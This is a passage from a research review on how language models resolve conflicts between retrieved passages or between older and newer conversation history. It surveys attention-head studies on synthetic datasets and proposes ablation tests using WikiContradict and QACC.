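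The collection is also less natural than it looks. Yang and colleagues count 70% of the items as preserved originals, but this only means that they took those items unaltered from other datasets. About a quarter of these come from AmbigDocs, which they list as synthetic. They name noisy, real-world retrieval as an open problem.

*STALE* (2026) examines a model's attention when an older and a newer conversation in an AI agent's history conflict. Attention from the question to both conversations was much stronger than attention from the newer conversation to the older one. This suggests that the model chooses between the conversations when it reads the question and does little to reconcile them beforehand. But attention alone doesn't establish cause, and the analysis used at most 20 examples per group.

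Researchers have identified attention heads only on constructed material. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used the attention of a head that is important for following the text to show which passage an answer came from. The method worked better than three alternatives but favoured earlier passages. In one example, one false passage places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara and another places it in Calgary. Both passages contradict the model's memory by design, so the test cannot show whether memory breaks ties between passages. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, silencing a few late heads improved performance by up to 10% in relative terms when one worked example was wrong, but those examples are also artificial.

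Several claims about pathways are therefore untested for real sources. Context heads identified using prompts with a single false sentence may copy from both web pages, from only the earlier one, or from neither. When two pages are otherwise equally convincing, memory heads may determine which one the model follows, or the order of the pages may have more influence. It is also unknown whether any head responds to a page's date or reliability.

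A first test could use WikiContradict's explicit cases. Researchers could ask a model each question without passages, keep the questions it reliably answers with one of the two versions, and then supply both passages in both orders. If memory heads make the model favour the memorised version, silencing them should reduce that version's lead by a similar amount in each order, and silencing random heads from the same layers should not. If context heads produce the earlier passage's advantage, silencing them should shrink that advantage. Researchers could then use QACC to test whether the same heads matter among ten search results, where several pages may repeat one answer and others may not answer the question.
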